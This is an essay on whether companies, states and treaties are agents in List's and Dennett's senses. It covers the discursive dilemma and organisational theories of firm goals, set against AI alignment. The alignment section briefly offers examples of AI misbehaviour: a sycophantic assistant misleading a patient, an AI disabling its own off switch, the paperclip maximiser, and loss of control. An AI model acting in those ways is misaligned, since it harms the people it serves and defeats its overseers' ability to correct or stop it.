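# Whether Institutions Are Agents That Can Be Aligned, and Whether Seeing Them So Helps AI Governance

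## What it means to call an institution an agent, and to align it

Journalists, lawyers and social scientists routinely write that a company wants to make a profit, a state seeks security, or a treaty aims to prevent war. Read literally, each of these statements attributes a goal to something other than a human being. The first is literally true only if the company itself has the goal, and not just its managers and shareholders. Similarly, the state would need an aim beyond those of its ministers and citizens. The treaty is a harder case because it is a text, and it is not obvious what in a text could have an aim.

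Philosophers and economists have long disagreed about how to interpret such sentences. The disagreement now matters for AI governance, the laws, standards and public bodies that societies use to try to control how people build and use artificial intelligence. A central worry in that field is that an AI system may pursue goals its makers did not intend. Several writers have replied that companies and states are already powerful artificial things of this kind, and that humanity has centuries of practice in trying to control them. The strength of that reply depends on what an agent is and what it takes to align one.

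### Rules, and the organisations that act under them

The word "institution" can mean a set of rules or an organisation. In his Nobel lecture, *Economic Performance Through Time*, the economist Douglass North (1994) used it only for the rules, the "humanly devised constraints that structure human interaction". These include formal rules such as laws and constitutions, informal ones such as conventions and codes of conduct, and the ways people enforce both. He defined organisations as groups of people with a common purpose, such as political parties, city councils, firms, trade unions, churches and universities. He compared institutions to the rules of a game and organisations to its players. North argued that the rules influence which organisations form, with pirate organisations forming where the rules reward piracy and firms where they reward production.

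In everyday English, people use "institution" more loosely, for marriage as well as for the Bank of England. In this wider sense, an organisation is an institution with members, roles and a way of making decisions.

Under this distinction, a treaty, meaning the agreed text, is a poor candidate for having aims of its own, because a set of rules has no members and decides nothing. The governments that signed it may have had aims, and the secretariat, the permanent staff that administers it, may have them too. Firms and ministries are better candidates because they gather information, make decisions and carry them out.

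### What makes something an agent

The philosopher Christian List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, gives a definition that applies to people, animals, machines and organisations alike. An agent is an entity, within some environment, that meets at least three conditions:

- It has representational states, which encode how it takes things to be (its "beliefs").
- It has motivational states, which encode how it would like things to be (its "desires" or "goals").
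- It can act on its environment in pursuit of those goals, in line with those beliefs.

A person who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants some and goes to fetch it meets all three conditions. A company's representational states might be its accounts and sales forecasts, and its motivational states might be the targets its board has adopted. It acts when its staff sign contracts or open factories in its name. The definition identifies what to look for, but it is disputed whether such records and targets amount to beliefs and goals of the company.

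This definition of agency does not require consciousness or feeling. It also does not require a grasp of right and wrong, which List treats as part of the more demanding notion of a moral agent. The pedestrians on a street at a given moment are not an agent, because nobody explains anything by ascribing beliefs and goals to them as a group. List counts even workers who strike together as many agents acting jointly, and reserves the term "group agent" for an organised collective that is itself an agent, over and above its members. Such a collective can be an agent even if its members disagree about what it should do. List's arguments that group agents are real, and that their attitudes can differ from those of their members, need a fuller treatment of their own.

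In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) proposed a test for belief based on behaviour, which can be applied to a company even though nobody can look inside one and find a belief. He distinguished three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, an observer uses the thing's material make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, the observer ignores the material and assumes the thing will work as designed, which is how most people predict when an alarm clock will ring. From the intentional stance, the observer treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. A chess player anticipates a computer's moves this way, usually without knowing how the program works.

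An obvious objection is that anything would pass the test. Dennett raised it himself with the example of a lectern. If we suppose that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, we correctly predict that it will not move. He answered that taking the stance does not improve the prediction, because everyone already knew what the lectern would do and chose the beliefs and desires to fit. By the same standard, saying that a company wants profit is informative only if it helps an observer predict decisions they would not otherwise have expected.

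Another objection is that the stance only reflects the ignorance of the person who takes it. Martians with a perfect knowledge of physics could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers without mentioning beliefs. Dennett replied that they would miss something real, which is that countless different finger movements, by different people, could have placed the same order for 500 shares and left the market in the same state. He held that people can choose whether to take the stance, but how well it works is an objective fact. His reply applies easily to organisations, where one official can replace another and the work goes on much as before.

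For Dennett, being reliably predictable in this way is all there is to having beliefs and desires. List treats predictive success as good evidence of agency, but holds that agency itself consists in meeting the three conditions. The two views classify most familiar cases the same way, but differ over what makes something an agent. A firm might behave as if it sought profit through decades of ordinary trade and then do something quite different in a war. Successful past predictions cannot settle whether it will, and someone who follows List has a reason to examine the procedures the firm uses to form its judgements and set its targets.

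### The other meaning of "agent"

Economists and lawyers use "agent" for someone who acts on another's behalf, as an estate agent does for a seller. "Delegate" is a clearer word for this role, and "principal" is the usual word for the party whose interests the delegate should serve. A company's shareholders are principals and its managers are their delegates. A traveller who tells an AI system to book a flight is a principal, and the system is the delegate. This meaning of "agent" is independent of the sense in which an agent is a system with goals. A wolf has goals but acts on nobody's behalf, while a company might both have goals and act as a delegate for its owners or the public.

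The economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling gave the delegate relation its standard form in 1976. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Against Corporate Contractualism*, their article introduced the idea of "agency cost", which arises when managers' decisions depart from those that would be best for shareholders. They also denied, in a well-known passage, that the firm is anything like a person. They wrote that most organisations are "simply legal fictions", and described the firm as a web of contracts in which many individuals with conflicting aims reach a balance. A critic of the theory complained on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) that some later readers went further and concluded that the corporation does not exist. So under the best-known theory of agents in economics, the company is not an agent in List's sense, and "the company wants profit" is shorthand for what certain people want and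 what their contracts give them reason to do.

### Alignment, and three ways in which it fails

A system is aligned to the degree that what it pursues matches the interests it should serve. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017) judged Facebook and Amazon misaligned because society had done nothing to align their goals with the public good. An AI assistant is misaligned with a patient's interests if it tells her what she hopes to hear when the truth would have sent her to a doctor, even if she likes the answer.

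Anyone making a claim about an institution's alignment has to specify whose interests they mean, because a company can serve its shareholders well and the public badly. The people who set up an institution may not have had the public in mind. North argued that those with the bargaining power to make new formal rules generally do so to serve their own interests rather than to achieve efficiency for society.

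The specification problem is the difficulty of stating a goal so that pursuing it as stated achieves what people meant. In *The Alignment Problem Is Not New*, the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly (2023) gives the institutional example of shareholder value. He argues that societies gave companies an overriding command to increase it, and that some obeyed by selling opioids or denying climate change. The share price here is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a goal. The stock AI example, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is an AI-run factory ordered to produce as many paperclips as possible, which takes over the world's resources and comes to regard people as an obstacle. Researchers treat specification as a problem in its own right. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) separates "defining the system's purpose" from building the system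 and from verifying that it works as specified. A system could work exactly as specified and still do harm if the specification was wrong.

Even a well-stated goal is of little use if nobody can tell whether the delegate is pursuing it. The oversight problem is the difficulty of checking a delegate that knows more, or can do more, than its overseer. O'Reilly recalls that bank regulators were slow to respond to the growth of complicated mortgage-backed securities before the financial crisis. AI is often hard to oversee because it acts quickly. More autonomous systems make it harder for people to intervene before a failure does harm, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

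An overseer who spots a fault must then be able to act on it. Corrigibility is a system's readiness to let people correct it, change it or shut it down. In another of O'Reilly's cases, Purdue Pharma, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin, showed little corrigibility when it lobbied regulators to limit the risk warnings they planned to give doctors. An AI system would show no corrigibility if it disabled its own off switch. ASIS International's account of the same 2026 safety report lists loss of control as a hypothesised risk, in which an AI system operates beyond anyone's control and regaining control can be expensive.

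### From Hobbes's artificial man to "slow AI"

The comparison between institutions and thinking machines is older than computers. In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes described the state as an "artificial man" that people build for their own protection, much as a craftsman builds a watch. Sovereignty is its soul, officials are its joints, and reward and punishment are the nerves that move each joint. Its purpose, which Hobbes called its "business", is the safety of the people.

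The modern version took shape in December 2017. Chiang argued that the machines of AI disaster stories, which pursue one goal without questioning whether it is a good idea, already exist in the form of corporations. He acknowledged that the people who run companies can question their goals, but said capitalism does not reward them for it. Later that month, another science-fiction writer, Charlie Stross, called corporations "very old, very slow" AIs in *Dude you broke the Future*, a talk at a congress in Leipzig. He dated their invention to between 1553 and 1844, the year a British law let people register a company for a fee instead of needing a royal charter or an act of Parliament. Stross said a company's overt goal may be to brew beer or sell life insurance, but all companies share an implicit goal of bringing in revenue, since those that fail to do so go bankrupt or are taken over by a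 larger rival. A writer at Boing Boing (2017), who held the same view, soon linked the talk to Chiang's essay.

Both authors doubted that superintelligent AI was a serious prospect, and they used the comparison to shift attention from imaginary machines to existing companies. O'Reilly, by contrast, later used it to draw lessons for AI from the failures of corporate governance, and proposed that governments register powerful AI models and require audits of them, as they do with companies. The comparison doesn't support one use over the other, because someone who thinks companies are dangerous may conclude either that AI is a distraction or that it will cause the same problems faster.

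Academic writers have made more careful versions of the slogan. List reversed it, describing group agents as a special case of AI whose "hardware" is social rather than electronic. The political theorist David Runciman spoke on the theme to AI researchers in *States, corporations, thinking machines* (2017), in the same year as the two science-fiction writers, and later wrote a book on it, *The Handover* (2023). He argues that modern states and corporations have more in common with smart machines than with their pre-modern forebears, chiefly because people can copy the model from one country to another and it works regardless of who staffs it. He also points out that states and corporations built AI and will compete to control it.

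Drawing on Hobbes, Runciman treats the state as an artificial agent because it can act on a scale that no individual can. On this reading, it need not think at all. Runciman therefore rejects the historian of science George Dyson's reading of *Leviathan* as a forecast of distributed machine intelligence. Hobbes never credited the state with intelligence of its own, and thought that people tended to be stupider in groups than singly. Runciman's claim is weaker than List's, whose definition requires an agent to represent how things are. Two people may therefore agree that "the state is an agent" when one means that it has great power to act and the other means that it has something like a view of the world and acts on it.

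### Two independent questions

Slogans such as "corporations are slow AI" conflate two claims. The first is that institutions are agents with their own beliefs and goals. The second is that aligning an institution is the same problem as aligning an AI system. A person can accept either claim without accepting the other.

Whether a company is an agent and whether aligning it is the same problem as aligning an AI system are separate questions. Someone who follows Jensen and Meckling will deny that a company wants anything. But its shareholders still have to state what they want from managers they cannot watch all day, much as a user does when handing a long task to an AI system. If the two cases are similar enough, the alignment problem is the same, even though only the AI case involves an agent beyond the individual people. Someone else may grant that a large company meets all of List's conditions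 for agency and still expect aligning it to be a different kind of task, because a company can act only if some of its members act, and those members can refuse. An AI system, as List observes, may need little or no human input once it is running.

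## How a group can hold views and goals that its members do not

To be an agent in List's sense, a company must have beliefs and goals of its own. If "the company believes" only meant that most of its members believe something, an observer who knew the members' opinions could drop the phrase without losing any information. The best-known argument that it means more than this starts from a puzzle about voting in courts.

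### Three judges and a contract

The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described a three-judge court deciding whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The defendant is liable if and only if a valid contract existed and the defendant's behaviour breached it. Suppose Judge 1 accepts both claims. Judge 2 thinks the contract was valid but was not breached. Judge 3 thinks the contract was not valid, but that the defendant's behaviour would have breached it if it had been.

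| | Valid contract (P) | Breach (Q) | Liable (P and Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

No judge has made a mistake in logic. But if the court adopts the majority view in each column, it holds that there was a valid contract, that the defendant breached it, and that the defendant is not liable. This happens because only Judge 1 belongs to both the majority that finds a valid contract and the majority that finds a breach. List and the philosopher Philip Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, called this a "discursive dilemma", because any group that reasons together about connected questions can face it.

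The court can avoid this inconsistency by voting only on P and Q and deriving the verdict from the results. This premise-based procedure makes the defendant liable and gives the court reasons that support its ruling, but it overrides two of the three judges, who would have found the defendant not liable. In the conclusion-based procedure, each judge works out a verdict and the court votes only on that. The defendant is found not liable, as most of the judges think right, but the court has trouble explaining why. A majority accepts each condition for liability, so to give consistent reasons the court would have to reject one of them against the majority, and the vote on the verdict does not determine which.

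A group can even adopt a decision that every member opposes. List and Pettit imagine the employees of a worker-owned company deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Each employee supports the purchase only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and the loss of pay is bearable. If there are three employees and each rejects a different one of these claims, every claim passes by two votes to one. Premise-based voting then commits the company to a sacrifice that all three oppose.

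### Why a better voting rule does not solve the problem

It is tempting to blame majority voting and look for a better aggregation rule, meaning a procedure that turns members' judgements into one collective judgement. List and Pettit proved that no such rule will do if it has to meet some modest-looking conditions. Their theorem covers any group of two or more people who judge at least two separate propositions, P and Q, along with "P and Q" and its negation. The conditions are:

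- **Universal domain.** The rule works for every possible combination of members' judgements, as long as each member's own judgements are complete, consistent and logically closed.
- **Anonymity.** The result stays the same if members swap opinions with one another, so nobody's judgement has special weight.
- **Systematicity.** The group's judgement on a proposition depends only on the members' judgements on that proposition, and it depends on them in the same way for every proposition.
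- **A rational output.** The group accepts each proposition or its negation (completeness), never accepts both (consistency), and accepts whatever follows from the other things it accepts (deductive closure).

No aggregation rule satisfies all of these conditions, as the example of the three judges shows. Anonymity and systematicity together imply that whether the group accepts a proposition can depend only on how many members accept it. Two judges accept P, two accept Q, and two accept the negation of "P and Q", so the court must accept all three propositions or none of them. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "P and Q", but that implies P, which it has not accepted.

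The proof extends to larger groups. If the number of members is odd, one can add people in pairs, one who accepts both P and Q and one who rejects both, and the three counts stay equal. If the number is even, equal numbers of members can accept "P and Q" and its negation, so the group has to accept both statements or neither.

Majority voting in a court with an odd number of judges meets the first three conditions, so its output must sometimes not be rational, as in the contract case. Rules that require a two-thirds majority or unanimity also fail, usually because they leave questions undecided. The theorem is related to Kenneth Arrow's more famous result about combining preferences.

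A group can avoid this problem by giving up any one of the conditions, but each option has a drawback. Universal domain is unnecessary if the members can be lined up in a single order so that, on every question, all those who say yes are on one side of all those who say no. Majority voting then reproduces the opinions of the person in the middle, which are consistent. Discussion might or might not bring a group closer to this pattern of opinion.

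Giving up anonymity means letting one person, or a few, decide, so the members no longer have an equal say. List and Pettit think company directors implicitly have this authority unless shareholders revolt. The group's views may then be only those of whoever is in charge.

Premise-based voting does not satisfy systematicity, because it treats some questions as prior to others. It works well when everyone agrees on which questions come first. But people often disagree about the order, and one person may start from a claim that another regards as the conclusion to be proved.

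A group can also give up completeness and accept only what a large enough share of its members support. If it faces *k* questions, requiring more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the votes guarantees that it never accepts both a proposition and its negation. The court faces three questions, so it would need more than two-thirds of the votes, which means all three judges, and it would decide nothing because they are not unanimous on any question. List and Pettit also considered letting the group contradict itself, but dismissed this because contradictory judgements cannot guide action.

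### From votes to a view of the group's own

A court might face the dilemma only occasionally, but many organisations have to take account of a growing record of past decisions. In another of List and Pettit's examples, a political party votes in January to cut taxes and in June to increase defence spending. In September it has to decide whether to cut spending elsewhere. Each position could win a majority even if the positions are inconsistent with one another, and members who lost the vote in January may be in the majority in September.

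The inference from such cases to group agents runs as follows:

1. An organisation that pursues aims over time keeps meeting questions on which its earlier decisions have a bearing.
2. If it settles every question separately by majority vote, it risks contradicting itself, and the theorem shows that similar rules do no better.
3. It cannot act on contradictory commitments, so it needs some way to restore consistency.
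4. When the majorities conflict, restoring consistency means overriding the majority on at least one question.
5. On that question, the organisation's view differs from that of most of its members, and an observer cannot work it out from their opinions on that question alone.
6. The organisation therefore has attitudes of its own.

In their later book, *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit described the result as a "surprising degree of autonomy". On their account, the members' contributions still determine what the group holds, but through a procedure that considers the questions together. Two courts whose judges have identical opinions can reach opposite verdicts if one court votes on the premises and the other on the conclusion.

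This argument does not apply to every organisation. A firm whose owner makes all the decisions does not face the dilemma, nor does a board whose members' opinions fall along a single spectrum. Either might still be an agent, but the theorem gives no reason to think its views differ from those of particular people.

There is also a puzzle about how a group agent gets started. Pettit holds that individuals become a group agent by committing to reason as a group. Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, finds it hard to see how they could do that unless they were already an agent. A possible answer is that the founders each agree to the rules as individuals, as people do when they sign a company's articles of association, and the group begins to reason once the rules are in place.

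### The case for taking group agents literally

The philosopher Anthony Quinton thought that all talk of a group's beliefs or wants was metaphorical, an indirect way of talking about its members. In his example, saying that the industrial working class is "determined" to resist a law against trade unions means that all or most industrial workers are. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, concedes that Quinton may be right about the working class, which is too amorphous to be an agent, but does not think he is right about firms, courts or states.

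List defends this realism about group agents with an argument from what social scientists need in order to explain things:

- **Premise 1.** Ascribing agency to certain organised collectives is indispensable for explaining their behaviour.
- **Premise 2.** If ascribing a property to something is indispensable for explaining its behaviour, this provisionally justifies the belief that it really has the property.
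- **Conclusion.** There is a provisional justification for believing that these collectives really are agents.

Premise 2 applies a general view in the philosophy of science that the best guide to what exists is what our best theories require. For example, physicists need electromagnetic fields to explain certain phenomena, which is a good reason to think that the fields are real. This justification is provisional because the theories might be wrong.

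Premise 1 is the easier of the two to challenge. List points out that economists model firms as rational pursuers of profit, and that one school of international relations models states as rational players in a game. This shows that the models are useful, but it does not show that they are indispensable. Many scholars who model states this way would not say that a state literally has desires. The discursive dilemma supports the premise by explaining why an observer who knew every member's opinion on a question might still mispredict what the organisation will do. Even so, List would have to establish the premise separately for each kind of organisation.

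Some people are drawn to realism for a moral reason. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank between Zeebrugge and Dover, and almost 200 people died. An inquiry found that the company's safety standards were very bad, but no individual bore legal responsibility on a scale that seemed to match the harm. If the company was an agent in its own right, it could bear the rest of the responsibility. List warns that the lack of anyone to blame, though perhaps regrettable, does not show that the company is the sort of thing that can be responsible.

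### Why a company may qualify and a crowd does not

In 1979 the philosopher Peter French argued that a corporation differs from a mere collection of people because it has an "internal decision structure". This structure consists of an organisation chart, which sets out who holds which position and who answers to whom, and a set of rules for recognising when a decision is the corporation's own. For example, a company has decided to merge if its directors vote for the merger at a properly called board meeting, but not if they agree on it over dinner. In French's view, this structure turns individuals' acts and intentions into those of the corporation.

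In *Five elements of group agency*, Pettit (2023) explains why such a structure matters. An agent has to pursue its goals flexibly, changing what it does as circumstances change. A sunflower turns to follow the sun, but it can cope with so little variation that it would be odd to call it an agent. A simple robot that sets fallen bottles upright comes closer, since it has to register each bottle's size, position and distance and adjust its movements to suit.

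Pettit's example of a group that falls short of being an agent is a set of strangers on a beach who see a child in danger in the water. None of them can save the child alone, so they form a human chain. They act together for a shared goal, but nothing about the group settles what it would have done if the child had been on a crumbling cliff. We could only guess what plan its members would have come up with. A company or a church has standing procedures for making new plans when the situation changes, and these procedures continue to operate when the staff change.

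A crowd of pedestrians lacks even the shared goal of the people on the beach. Strikers share a goal and may coordinate closely. But if the employer offers half of what they asked for, the strikers, considered simply as people who have stopped work, have no procedure for deciding whether that is enough, and what happens next depends on what each of them does. The trade union that called the strike may well have such a procedure. Pettit counts trade unions as group agents, so the strike can be the act of a group agent even though the strikers themselves are not one.

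### Whether the individuals are enough

The philosopher Kirk Ludwig accepts that people act together, but holds that only individuals are agents and all actions are theirs. Part of his argument is that every action starts with what he calls a primitive action, something a person does directly and not by doing something else, such as moving a hand. Since a group has no hand to move, Ludwig concludes that groups, strictly speaking, perform no actions, although it is sensible enough to talk as if they did.

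He analyses institutional action in terms of roles. When a court finds a defendant liable, people who hold the office of judge vote and sign a document, and other people accept these acts as a ruling. This account easily handles the discursive dilemma. The ruling exists because the judges followed a rule that produces rulings, and neither any person nor a separate group mind has to believe that the defendant is liable.

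Ludwig explains convincingly who does the moving and signing. But List's definition requires only that an agent can affect its environment in pursuit of its goals, and it leaves open whether the agent does this through its own limbs or through other agents. The role-based account is also less useful for predicting what the court will do next, which requires knowing what the court has already held and what follows from it, whoever the judges now are. Ludwig can describe this record as a set of documents that officials feel bound by. The two sides then agree about nearly everything that happens, but disagree about whether a record that works this way amounts to a set of beliefs.

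In *Eliminating Group Agency*, Lars Moen (2023) argues that realists overlook strategic voting by group members. Suppose that Judge 2 in the contract case wants above all for the defendant to be found not liable. Under premise-based voting, an honest vote for P helps make the defendant liable. Judge 2 can prevent this by voting against P, which then fails two to one.

Now suppose the court votes on the conclusion, and Judges 2 and 3 care most about having the court endorse the premise that each of them accepts. They will both vote for liability, because that is the only verdict consistent with it. According to Moen's *Groups as fictional agents* (2023), the court rejects liability under either procedure if its members care most about the verdict, and accepts it under either procedure if they care most about the premises. So the members' preferences determine the outcome, and the procedure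 that was supposed to give the group a mind of its own makes no difference.

Moen adds that whoever sets the agenda can also influence the result. If Judge 2 can arrange for the court to vote on liability alone, the defendant goes free. Opportunities for manipulation nearly always exist, because any voting procedure with at least three possible outcomes can be manipulated unless one person dictates the result. Moen concludes that group agency is at most a useful fiction. He reasons that we should ascribe no more mind to a system than we need to explain its behaviour, and that the members' minds are enough to explain what the group does.

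Pettit had already replied to the general charge that group agents are fictions in *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions* (2014). One version of the charge treats group attitudes as a figure of speech for the members' attitudes. Pettit replied that the two differ in the discursive dilemma. Another version, which he traced to Hobbes, is that a group only borrows the voice of a ruler or a majority. Pettit answered that a majority cannot serve as a reliable voice, since it may contradict itself. The third version treats group agency as a convenient model for predicting what people will do together. Here Pettit relied on Dennett's view that anything interpretable as an agent is one, which implies that if the model works, the group's agency is not fictional.

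Moen accepts that majorities can be inconsistent, but denies that this puts the outcome beyond the members' control. Whether Moen is right depends partly on how people actually vote. If judges usually answer each question honestly because they think it is their duty, two courts with like-minded judges can reach opposite verdicts because they use different procedures. Moen can describe honest judges as people who care more about the premises than about the verdict. But this requires independent evidence of what the judges care about, because if we infer it from how they voted, the explanation will fit any result. Dennett saw the same problem with ascribing desires to a lectern.

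His account is also more persuasive for a single meeting than for a long series of decisions, because it is hard to vote strategically without knowing which questions will come up later. The party members who voted for tax cuts in January may not have known that the vote would commit them on public services in September, and some may have left by then.

Moen's other argument is harder to answer. Suppose all three judges are certain that the contract was valid, but two of them see no breach and badly want the defendant to go free. Not knowing how the others will vote, these two vote against both premises to be safe. The court then denies the existence of a contract that all its members believe in. An observer who treats the court as a rational agent expects it to accept what is obviously true, and will be baffled. The explanation lies entirely with the individual judges. List and Pettit described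 members as the group's "eyes and ears", but Moen's objection is that human eyes do not give false reports to influence what their owner does. A realist can reply that an organisation may still be an agent if its members rarely do this. But asking what the organisation believes becomes less useful as its members have more to gain by misreporting what they know.

### The objection from human evolution

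In *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, the philosopher Irina Spiegel (2026) makes a different argument against the idea of group agents, drawing on the work of the psychologist Michael Tomasello. Tomasello hypothesizes that human cooperation evolved in two steps. About two million years ago, a change in their environment forced early humans to hunt together or starve, and they developed the ability to form a joint goal with a partner. About 150,000 years ago, as groups grew, people began to coordinate with strangers through conventions that everyone in their culture knew. Chimpanzees that hunt monkeys together seem unable to form joint goals. Each apparently wants to catch the prey for itself, and they tend to fight over the meat.

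Spiegel argues that this account explains human group behaviour without mentioning any agents except individuals, who "synchronise" their intentions. When Tomasello writes of a group agent, Spiegel reads this as shorthand. On this view, the discursive dilemma gives us no reason to posit a group mind. If the members' judgements do not combine into a consistent whole, we could say that the attempt to form a group view has failed, or that the members went along with some output anyway. Spiegel grants that it is often simpler to talk about groups, and compares this to thermodynamics. Thermodynamics describes a gas far more briefly than we could by describing every particle, but it reduces to the statistics of the particles.

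The comparison does not clearly support Spiegel's side. Physicists explain the temperature of a gas by the motion of its particles, but they do not usually conclude that temperature is unreal. If a company's beliefs reduce in the same way to what its members do, those beliefs may be just as real. Tomasello's evidence concerns how individuals became able to cooperate, and it does not show whether what they later built with that ability, such as a company with accounts and a board, meets the conditions for agency.

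Spiegel's suggestion that members simply go along with the output is close to Pettit's view that human group agents exist only because their members knowingly play their parts. But someone can go along with a decision without sharing the view behind it, as a judge does when he applies a precedent he thinks is mistaken.

Spiegel also objects to punishing groups. When the US Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook about five billion dollars over privacy violations, the cost could fall on employees and investors who had known nothing about the violations. This is a serious worry about fairness, and it would remain even if everyone agreed that Facebook is an agent, because people would still pay the fine.

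### From judgements to goals

The theorem is about judgements, and it carries over to goals only in part. Groups often adopt goals by voting on propositions such as "we should cut taxes" or "we should buy the safety guard". These propositions are logically connected to others, so the discursive dilemma applies to them directly. This is how the worker-owned company could set out to do something none of its employees wanted.

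A goal can also take the form of a ranking of outcomes from most to least preferred. List and Pettit treat combining rankings as a separate problem, because it does not involve drawing a conclusion from premises. Their theorem on judgements therefore does not guarantee that an organisation has a stable ranking of outcomes. A company could have a consistent set of official views while its priorities shifted from one meeting to the next. A companion paper, *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2004), compares the theorem with two established results about preferences.

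Something much simpler than a voting paradox can also give an organisation a goal that few of its members care about. Pettit observes that members must know they are contributing to what the group does but need not want it to succeed. Someone might work for a mining company only for the wages, which they might need to avoid starving. If enough of its workers are in this position, the company can pursue a goal that very few of them share.

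In most companies, though, somebody does share the goal. The directors may want profit because their pay depends on it, and then "the company wants profit" can again be read Quinton's way, as meaning that the directors do. Pettit's requirement of flexibility suggests how to tell whether the goal is the company's own. The case that a bank has its own goal is stronger if it finds new ways to pursue the same end when the law or the market changes, and keeps doing so under chief executives who would each have preferred something else. Even then, an observer would have to rule out that competition was forcing every bank to behave alike. If the bank changes course whenever a new chief executive arrives, the goal probably belonged to the chief executive.

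## What firms pursue, according to organisational theory and pricing data

The firm in an economics textbook makes every decision to maximise profit, given its costs and the demand for its products. If real firms were like this, an outsider could predict their behaviour without knowing how they work inside. Herbert Simon, a Nobel laureate in economics and a founder of artificial intelligence research, called such behaviour "substantively rational", meaning that it suits the actor's goals within the limits of the situation. Simon pointed out that, by this definition, the only thing that matters about the actor is its goals. Two airlines with the same goal, planes and customers would charge the same fares, however they organised their departments.

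This suggests a way to test the textbook view. If an outsider who knows a firm's supposed goal and its circumstances predicts its prices wrongly, but predicts them correctly after learning which department decides what, then "the firm wants profit" leaves out much of what produces the prices. Organisational theorists have argued since the mid-twentieth century that this is normal, though they disagree about what should replace the single goal.

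### Goals as constraints

A company that mixes animal feed can look for the cheapest mix that contains enough protein, or for the mix with the most protein that it can make at a given cost. Cost and nutrition matter to both decisions, and the company may end up with the same mix either way, even though an observer might call cost the goal in the first case and nutrition in the second. In *On the Concept of Organizational Goal* (1964), Simon concluded that singling out one requirement as "the goal" is often arbitrary, and that an organisation's goal is better understood as the whole set of constraints that an acceptable decision must satisfy.

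On this account, people in firms search only until they find an option that meets all the constraints, rather than comparing every option to find the best. Simon called this "satisficing". They start searching again when a result falls below the required level, and that level moves gradually with experience. Profit is one of the constraints. According to TheorizeIt's *Administrative behavior, theory of*, in theories of this kind a firm must earn at least some critical level of profit, beyond which other goals take priority.

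Simon's account also explains how a constraint can belong to the organisation rather than to a person. A purchasing officer has to keep enough stock, stay within a budget and use approved suppliers. These requirements come with the job, so the next officer will face them too, whatever either of them privately wants. Simon's firm therefore has something like a goal, but it is a list of thresholds spread across many jobs, and possibly nobody has checked that all of them can be met at once.

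### The firm as a coalition

Richard Cyert and James March wrote in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963) that "People (i.e., individuals) have goals; collectivities of people do not" (quoted in Gibbons 2019, *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics*). They saw a firm as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders, suppliers and others who want different things and never fully settle their differences. This is the classic statement of the coalition view, in which an organisation's behaviour results from bargaining, routine and incentives among its members.

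Members join the coalition in return for what Cyert and March called side payments. These can be money but are often promises about policy, so the bargaining that holds the coalition together also determines what the firm will try to do. In Gibbons's example, a business school dean wins over a majority of the faculty by promising to favour strategy over finance. The school then has a "goal" of becoming strong in strategy because the dean needed votes.

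The resulting commitments may contradict one another. The sales department wants to promise every customer a quick delivery, while the production department wants long, uninterrupted runs of one product. According to Cyert and March, firms usually live with such conflicts by attending to goals one at a time. Managers respond to complaints from sales one month and from production the next. The two demands rarely come up at the same meeting, so nobody has to reconcile them. Spare resources help, since a firm with a full warehouse can satisfy both departments for a while.

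Cyert and March also expected departments to slant the information they pass on to influence decisions, and expected recipients to allow for the slant. Gibbons notes that economists only began to model this seriously around 1981. He contrasts March with Simon, who focused mainly on people's limited ability to process information and asked how an organisation could be more rational than its members. March focused mainly on conflicts of interest, and asked why an organisation might be less rational than its members. Gibbons thinks both happen, but finds March's question more useful for understanding real organisations.

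### Decisions that depend on timing

Bargaining assumes that the participants know what they want. *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (Cohen, March and Olsen, 1972) describes organisations in which this is doubtful. The model came mainly from studies of universities, where goals were vague, nobody fully understood the organisation's processes, and people drifted in and out of decisions. The paper compares an occasion for making a decision, such as a vacancy or a budget round, to a garbage can into which people throw whatever problems and solutions they have at the time. Someone who wants to sell a computer system, for instance, has a solution and looks for a problem it might solve.

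They turned this idea into a computer simulation with ten decisions to make, twenty problems, ten participants and twenty time periods. In each period, every participant works on whichever open decision is closest to completion, out of those they are allowed to take part in. Problems attach themselves to decisions by the same rule. A decision is complete once the participants have spent enough energy on it to deal with all the problems then attached to it. This can happen in three ways:

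- **Resolution.** The participants work through the attached problems.
- **Oversight.** They make the decision quickly, before any problem has become attached to it.
- **Flight.** The problems move to some other decision, and the participants can then complete the first one without having solved anything.

Cohen and his co-authors ran 324 versions of their simulation, varying the workload, the order of arrivals, how energy was distributed and the rules on who could take part in what. On average, the simulated organisations made nine of their ten decisions but left 12.3 of the twenty problems unsolved. Only 40% of the decisions resolved any problem. Even under the lightest load, when participants had three times the energy needed to solve everything, only 55% did. In versions with a hierarchy, important early decisions were the most likely to go through by flight or oversight (86%, against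 54% for unimportant early ones).

The simulation shows that an organisation can keep producing decisions without anything that looks like a goal. It does not show that real organisations work this way, because nobody in the model cares which problems get solved, and the results depend heavily on the rule that draws everyone to the decision nearest completion. Cohen and colleagues thought the model described part of what almost any organisation does, part of the time, and fitted public and educational bodies better than most.

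### A web of contracts

Jensen and Meckling, who saw the firm as a web of contracts, rejected organisational goals for a different reason. In their 1976 article they compared a firm's behaviour to a market's. The price of wheat comes from the choices of many farmers, millers and traders, and they thought asking what a firm wants was as mistaken as asking what the wheat market wants. In *On the origins, meaning and influence of Jensen and Meckling's definition*, Gindis says he thinks their unusual definition of the firm was partly a response to American politics in the early and mid-1970s.

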